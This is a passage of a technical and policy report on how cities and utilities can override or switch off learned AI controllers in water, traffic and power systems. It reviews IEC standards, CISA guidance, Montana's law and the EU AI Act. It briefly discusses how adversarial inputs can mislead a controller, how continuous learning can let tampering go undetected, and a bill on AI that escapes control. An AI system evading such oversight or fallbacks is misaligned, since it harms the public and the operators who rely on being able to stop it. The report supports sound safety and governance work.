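| Locking an idle screen | The operator has to log in before acting | Guidance advises against it on screens that operators need for immediate responses |
| Requiring two people to approve an action | The second person isn't there | Guidance advises against it where safety requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown |
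| Giving each user limited permissions | The operator on shift lacks the right permission | From security level 3, a supervisor can lift the limits for a set time |
| Cutting a zone off from other networks | The plant loses outside data and commands | Essential functions must continue inside the isolated zone |

Login checks must not prevent a trip from acting either, so a safety function never has to wait for a password.

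These exceptions weaken security, because an account that never locks gives an intruder unlimited guesses at its password. The utility can compensate by restricting that account to a console in a locked control room. It can also rely on a hand-off-auto switch, which needs no password, as long as the building or cabinet has a good lock and the staff on duty have the key.

The last row of the table is the most useful in practice for a learned controller. During an attack, the utility may first cut off the zone that contains the controller. The PLCs then have to detect the missing heartbeat and switch to the fallback, and the operators' screens have to keep working. If the handover requires a command from the learned controller's own computer, isolating that computer also disables the override.

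### Outputs with a predetermined state

Part 3-3 also requires that a control system can set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. Part 4-2 has a similar requirement for individual components. The owner can choose to remove power, hold the last good value or apply a fixed value.

No single fault response suits every output. Removing power is wrong for a chlorine pump unless the outlet valve closes too. Holding the last value works if that value was sensible, but it may not have been if the fault began before anyone detected it. A fixed dose of 2.0 mg/L avoids that problem, provided the PLC still adjusts the pump's speed to the flow. On a sewer gate, holding the position might be right in dry weather and wrong in a storm. The standard ensures that the equipment offers a choice of responses, but the utility has to choose one for each output.

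Like a watchdog timer, the requirement does not protect against a learned controller that sends bad setpoints on time. The closest protection in Part 3-3 is its requirement to check the content of inputs that affect the process. A value limit in the PLC, like the one that would have stopped the Oldsmar setpoint, meets that requirement.

### What neither family settles

Neither standard specifies how much a learning controller must change before it counts as modified. TR 5469 warns that with continuous learning, a function "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" behaviour. Its best suggestion is that engineers list in advance the events that could trigger an update, such as a detected anomaly, and write a protocol for what happens then. For a controller that retrains every week, the protocol could specify the data, the tests and the scores a new version has to reach. It is hard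 to see how engineers could carry out such a protocol for a controller that retrains every five minutes.

Continuous learning also makes a basic security check harder. IEC 62443 requires systems to detect unauthorised changes to software and stored data, and a common method is to compare each file with a recorded fingerprint. A frozen policy should match its fingerprint until the next release, but one that keeps learning soon stops matching. The utility then has to approve each new version automatically or exclude the policy from the check. Excluding it means an intruder can alter the policy unnoticed.

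An attacker may be able to mislead a controller through its inputs, without access to its policy. TR 5469 distinguishes inputs that make software malfunction, which IEC 62443 and similar standards address, from inputs that lead a correctly working model to a wrong answer. It says existing standards are insufficient for the second kind. A controller that keeps learning is more exposed because false readings can change its later decisions as well as the present one. Neither the IEC 61508 series nor the IEC 62443 series gives a test for whether a controller is fit to return to service after it has drifted or engineers have rolled it back.

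Learning on a live plant also involves experiments. According to TR 5469, an agent that tries random settings on a dangerous process is at least as risky as a robot exploring its surroundings. The document gives no figure for how much experimenting is acceptable.

### Is a fixed safety layer enough?

Some engineers would reply that these questions do not need to be settled, because a city should treat the learned controller as untrustworthy from the start and put a conventional, unchanging safety layer around it. They would point out that IEC 61508 already assumes that ordinary control systems fail, and that nobody revalidates the safety trip each time human operators learn, forget or change shifts. Level D in TR 5469 supports this position, since it allows learning in service where separation and limits protect the safety function.

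A changing controller can raise the demand rate after engineers have designed the trip. Supporters of the fixed layer have a good answer to this objection, which is to design the trip for frequent demands from the start. The second set of SIL bands then applies, and engineers assume that any dangerous failure of the trip leads to the accident. In the chlorine example, the trip may fail dangerously at most 0.0002 times a year, or about 23 times per billion hours, which is SIL 3. This limit holds however often the controller triggers the trip, so the utility has to pay for a better trip but no longer has to predict how the policy will behave.

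Engineers still have to predict the hazards when they design the safety layer. A learning controller might learn to hold chlorine at 2.4 mg/L for months without reaching a trip point of 2.5 mg/L. If the engineers chose that trip point assuming that high doses would last only minutes, the safety layer would work as designed but give no protection against the long exposure. The utility could add a limit on the monthly average, but only after someone had recognized the hazard. Engineers also need to verify the layer again when the plant changes. A larger dosing pump, for example, may raise the chlorine level faster than the old trip can respond.

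Frequent trips also threaten the water supply, because each one closes the outlet valve and draws down the town's stored water. The fixed layer keeps people safe, but the utility would still have to switch off a controller that triggered it every week.

The case for a fixed layer is strongest where engineers can measure the danger directly and the safe state is simple. Conflicting green lights meet both conditions, and so does a chlorine overdose at a plant with enough storage. The case is weaker for a sewer network in a storm or a regional power grid, where the safe position of one gate or breaker depends on all the others. A fixed rule at each site can't guarantee the safety of the whole network, so the utility also needs evidence about the controller itself.

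## Government guidance and law on switching AI off

Because IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 are voluntary by default, whether a city must be able to switch off a learned controller is mostly up to governments. Three government texts address this question directly. In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance for anyone adding AI to operational technology. Earlier that year, Montana passed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which covers AI-controlled infrastructure, after removing the shutdown duty in the original bill. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a stop function for AI systems classed as high-risk.

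| Text | Who must be able to stop the AI | How fast | What takes over | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | The plant's owner or operator | No figure | Conventional automation or manual control | No |
| Montana bill as introduced | The organisation using the AI | "Within a reasonable amount of time" | Human control, with a tested fallback | Never became law |
| Montana law as enacted | Nobody | No requirement | No requirement | Yes, but it requires only a written policy |
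| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The people assigned to oversee the AI | No figure | A "safe state", possibly with a backup | Yes, once the duties apply |

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Three of the nine agencies are American. The others come from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Four of their recommendations concern override:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.
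- Set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a safety or performance level.
- Make sure every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control.
- Add the AI's possible failures to the plant's safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.

A disclaimer makes all of this guidance voluntary, but a regulator or an insurer might still ask a utility why it ignored the advice.

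The agencies give no sample thresholds. A usable threshold needs a measurement, a limit, a length of time and a named fallback, like the dosing plant's rule of switching to the PI loop after three clipped requests in a row. It also has to avoid too many false alarms, and the agencies advise operators to compare false positives with the rate of real problems. If a controller malfunctions once a year and a check every five minutes wrongly reports a fault once in 10,000 times, the roughly 105,000 checks a year will cause ten or eleven unnecessary handovers for each necessary one. Requiring three bad results in a row would almost eliminate these handovers if the errors were independent. But a dirty sensor produces the same error every time, so the check should use a second sensor.

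The agencies tell operators buying products with AI features to specify in the contract when they can disable those features, with the operator in control of the switch, and to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines, which would let engineers tell after an override whether the controller or a person had changed a setpoint.

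The guidance suits advisory tools better than controllers. Its worked example of monitoring is a maintenance predictor with read-only access to plant data, and its preferred designs push data out of the plant's network without giving outsiders standing access. ODIN fits this pattern because staff enter its recommendations by hand, but a cloud-hosted signal controller like Manchester's does not, because it has to send commands back into the network.

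### Is a person in the loop too slow?

Many learned controllers are useful because they act more often than people can. Nobody could approve every speed limit on I-24, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal spread too quickly for a person to work out a response. If "in the loop" means approving every action, the advice rules out most of the controllers that save labour or respond quickly.

CISA and its partners mainly discuss the delay that AI itself adds. They warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, that these requirements vary greatly by sector, and that delay matters more when the AI takes part in control. Cloud connections can add to this delay. They also give "latency limitations" as one reason to keep a person in the loop. Because a person adds more delay, this advice makes more sense as a way to keep AI out of the fastest control loops and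 use it only in processes where someone has time to check.

The agencies also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. This supports caution about such controllers, but it also weakens the case for relying on a person to catch problems.

Their more detailed advice allows operators to approve only some of the AI's decisions. Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention. If a dosing agent sends a setpoint every five minutes and 2% of them cross such a threshold, the operator has about six decisions to make a day instead of 288. If each decision takes 20 minutes, four cycles pass before the operator answers, so engineers still have to decide what the pump does during that time.

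For anything faster, a utility could reasonably follow the guidance by having people set and test the thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, and having a PLC make the switch when one is crossed.

### Montana's deleted off switch

Senator Daniel Zolnikov's bill was mainly about limiting regulation. It declared a right to own and use computing equipment for lawful purposes, and allowed the government to restrict that right only for compelling reasons. But it also contained a short section on infrastructure "controlled in whole or in part" by AI, with three duties for the deployer, the organisation using the system:

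1. Be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time".
2. Consider, when carrying out a full shutdown, what disruption it might cause.
3. Adopt a risk management policy with a fallback mechanism, so that the facility can keep operating without the AI, then test the policy and review it every year.

These duties described fairly well what a plant needs. The second recognised that switching a system off can be dangerous, and the third required the deployer to test the policy. The bill's weakness was that it did not define "reasonable". Ten minutes might be reasonable for a coagulant dose but far too long for grid voltage. A regulator or court would have had to decide the meaning case by case.

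The shutdown duty was removed from the bill in the first committee. A Montana Legislature amendment requested by Zolnikov himself replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) records votes of 13–0 in the Senate committee, 50–0 in the full Senate and 61–38 in the House. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

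Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure Controlled By Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The policy must consider NIST's AI risk framework, an international standard or another recognised framework. A plan the deployer has already written under federal requirements also counts.

The wording sets no deadline for the policy and doesn't require anyone to test, review or follow it. The act as the Montana Legislature passed it contains no penalty either. A utility only has to consider NIST's framework, which calls for ways to disengage or deactivate AI that performs badly, but a careful utility may still end up with an off switch as a result. The policy is also written after deployment, when a hand-off-auto switch or a fallback program is much harder to add than it would have been in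 the original design.

### Fences, signs and consequential decisions

The law applies only if both the facility and the AI meet its definitions. The facility definition comes from the state's trespass rules, which the Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) sets out as amended that year. The list includes water intakes and treatment plants, wastewater plants, pump stations, power stations, substations and electrical control centres. Each counts only if a fence or similar barrier completely encloses it, or if signs clearly forbid entry. That condition makes sense for prosecuting intruders, but it means a duty concerning AI could depend on whether a pump station has a fence or a sign. Traffic signals and road-control centres are not on the list.

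The AI must also be "critical", which Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines as making a "consequential decision" or being a substantial factor in one. The code does not define "consequential decision", but it excludes several kinds of AI, including systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" or prepare for someone else's assessment. A utility could plausibly argue that changing a chlorine dose every five minutes is a narrow procedural task. An opponent could also plausibly argue that the dose is consequential because it affects the whole town's water.

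Montana's law counts only systems based on machine learning as AI. Louisville's sewer controller uses conventional optimisation, so it would probably be outside the law even in Montana, although it controls much more equipment than a single dosing agent. The bill as introduced had the same gap, but it would have applied to more learned controllers because it did not require the AI to be "critical".

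### The arguments over the Montana law

According to MultiState, Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were regulating AI out of "fear-mongering" and making things "unfair to business". Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports such laws, argue that people should be free to use lawful computing tools unless the government can justify a narrow restriction. They believe Montana combined this freedom with suitable safeguards for infrastructure.

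The published accounts of the law give no reason for Zolnikov's amendment, which replaced a fixed shutdown duty with a policy requirement. A reasonable argument for the change is that plants differ, and a rule written around an off switch might encourage operators to install one without deciding what runs next, while a policy can cover the whole handover. But the original bill already required a fallback and a plan for continuing operations, so this argument doesn't explain why the shutdown duty had to be removed.

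Its supporters do not need the deletion. Barkley and Chinault write that lawmakers can require "human override mechanisms" in especially sensitive settings without undermining the right to compute.

Critics have focused on the broader limits on regulation. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* argues that such laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as large companies are racing to build data centres. LSSC, a group that defends local government powers, objects in *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) to the very high legal standard that most of these bills would impose on local rules.

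The Montana law could also affect off-switch requirements, because it requires restrictions on private computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the enacted law lists only the development of a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a county could still try to require an off switch at a privately owned waterworks, but the requirement would be harder to justify. A city could presumably still set such a rule for its own plants.

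Some advocates describe the deleted duty as if it were law. The Mackinac Center (2026), a free-market think tank in Michigan, writes that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review. The Palmetto Promise Institute's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* also credits Montana with override mechanisms. LegiScan still lists the act under a title about "requiring shutdowns", which may have contributed to the mistake. The mistake could lead a legislator in another state to copy the enacted text, believing that it guarantees human control.

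### What other states copied

None of the related bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Virginia or New Hampshire contains Montana's original shutdown duty, but three of them have a version of the risk policy.

| Bill | Duty for operators of AI-controlled infrastructure | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 392 | Put a policy in place before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards | Out of House committee, no House passage recorded |
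| South Carolina H 4657 | Nearly identical to Montana's enacted duty | In House committee, January 2026 |
| Virginia HB 1521 | Write a policy, follow it and review it every year | Postponed in committee in February 2026 and listed as dead |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | None | Did not become law, sent to interim study |

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* improves on Montana's wording by requiring the operator to implement a policy that conforms to a recognised framework. The bill's official status page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*, shows that a committee has approved it. Public utilities would also have to comply. In *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Cape (2025) expects that state and local bodies that use AI to control infrastructure will have to pay to write and adopt the policy.

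The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats Montana's enacted duty almost word for word, including a reference to "ISO/IEC 4200", probably a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. Ohio's bill contains the same reference. Unlike Montana's, South Carolina's definition of critical infrastructure comes from federal law and doesn't depend on fences or signs.

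The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026) would have imposed the strongest duty. An officer would have had to certify compliance every year, with penalties of up to $10,000 for a missing or false certificate. An operator that followed its policy would have had some protection from damages claims, except claims for injury or death. The bill covered only AI that controls a facility "without contemporaneous human oversight", so a utility might have avoided the duty by assigning someone to watch a screen. LegiScan's *VA HB1521* (2026) lists the bill as postponed.

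New Hampshire's bill, in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), mentions infrastructure policies only as an example of a permissible government interest. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that the bill failed to become law. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a conservative association of state legislators, also mentions infrastructure policies only as such an example. A state that starts from ALEC's model therefore limits regulation without placing any duty on operators, unless its legislators add one.

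### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a "safety component" in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A component qualifies under Article 3 if it performs a safety function, or if its failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, which helps to interpret the Act, describes safety components more narrowly, as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring.

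These definitions give uneven results when applied to controllers like those in the earlier cases. A regulator could disagree with the interpretations below.

| Controller | Likely status if used in the EU |
|---|---|
| Speed limits that warn of queues, as on I-24 | Probably a safety component, because protecting drivers is its main purpose and the road works without it |
| Signal timing behind a conflict monitor | Unclear, because a bad policy mostly causes delay |
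| Chlorine dosing | Probably covered under Article 3, because a wrong dose can harm people |
| Coagulant dosing | Weaker case, because membranes and chlorination follow |
| Grid voltage control | Unclear, and dependent on whether its failure could endanger people or equipment |
| Sewer gates under MPC | Probably outside, because Annex III lists water supply but not sewers |

A strong conventional safety layer can thus weaken the case for classifying a controller as high-risk, and so for legally requiring a stop function. That is defensible if the layer contains every dangerous failure, but the supplier is the first to judge whether it does. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task. Montana's exclusions closely follow the Article 6 exemptions.

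### Stopping a high-risk system

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The article sets no time limit but requires measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. A button that takes ten minutes to work would be hard to defend on a system that can cause harm within one minute.

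The requirement to halt applies to the AI system, not the waterworks, so a supplier could provide a button that stops new dose setpoints and leaves the PLC holding the last one. That setpoint may be bad, so the supplier and the utility need to agree on a fallback before the system goes into service. Article 15 lets suppliers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans but does not prescribe a particular fallback controller.

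Article 26 of the Act also requires the utility to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. This is more demanding than Montana's written policy, because a stop button is of little use at night if the only person authorized to press it is unavailable. If a failure causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, Article 73 requires a report to the authorities within two days of discovery.

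### Systems that continue to learn

The EU AI Act allows high-risk AI to keep learning in service, but Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). Lawmakers may have been thinking mainly of discrimination, but feedback loops can also form in a water plant. If an agent settles on low coagulant doses, its new data will come mostly from low doses, and it will get little evidence about whether higher doses would work better. Testing each new version on data from a wider range of doses would help address this.

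The Act also addresses when learning counts as a modification, which IEC 61508 leaves open. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the supplier determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

Suppose a supplier documents that its chlorine agent will retrain every week, keep the dose between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L, and adopt a new version only if that version passes a fixed set of storm tests. A weekly update that meets these conditions needs no new assessment. Raising the upper limit to 4.0 mg/L would fall outside the plan, and would count as a substantial modification if it affected compliance with the Act.

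This works well for periodic retraining. It is harder to apply to a policy that changes every five minutes, because the exception covers changes in performance as well as in the software. Documenting only the dose limits would not show how well the agent will perform within them, so the supplier would probably also need to state how far performance may drift, how it measures the drift, and when the plant returns to an earlier version or the fallback.

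Suppliers of infrastructure systems in Annex III carry out the compliance assessment themselves, and no outside body has to approve the result. Authorities can inspect the documents later and order a supplier to correct or withdraw a system. For a large company, fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far fines apply to its public bodies.

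### Dates and proposals in 2026

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting technical standards were late. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include those for traffic, water and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety laws. A city signing a contract should confirm these dates in the current consolidated text of the Act, because a provisional agreement has no legal effect until the institutions formally adopt it.

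The Act generally covers a high-risk system already in service on the start date only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

Apart from the EU's timetable, no government seems to have adopted a binding rule in 2026 that specifically requires a city or utility to be able to switch off a learned controller. Two proposals use the term "kill switch" but have a different purpose. According to the German broadcaster DW, a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act is aimed at AI models that escape control, and would also require incident reports and preserved forensic records. In Britain, one member of parliament proposed letting the government order the shutdown of a compromised AI system, or of the data centre running it, if it threatened large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, according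 to NEPIC, a process-industry group.

Such an order could itself disrupt a city. If the data centre hosted a signal controller like Manchester's, every junction using it would lose its instructions simultaneously. Each roadside cabinet would need its own working timing plan before anyone could safely carry out the order.
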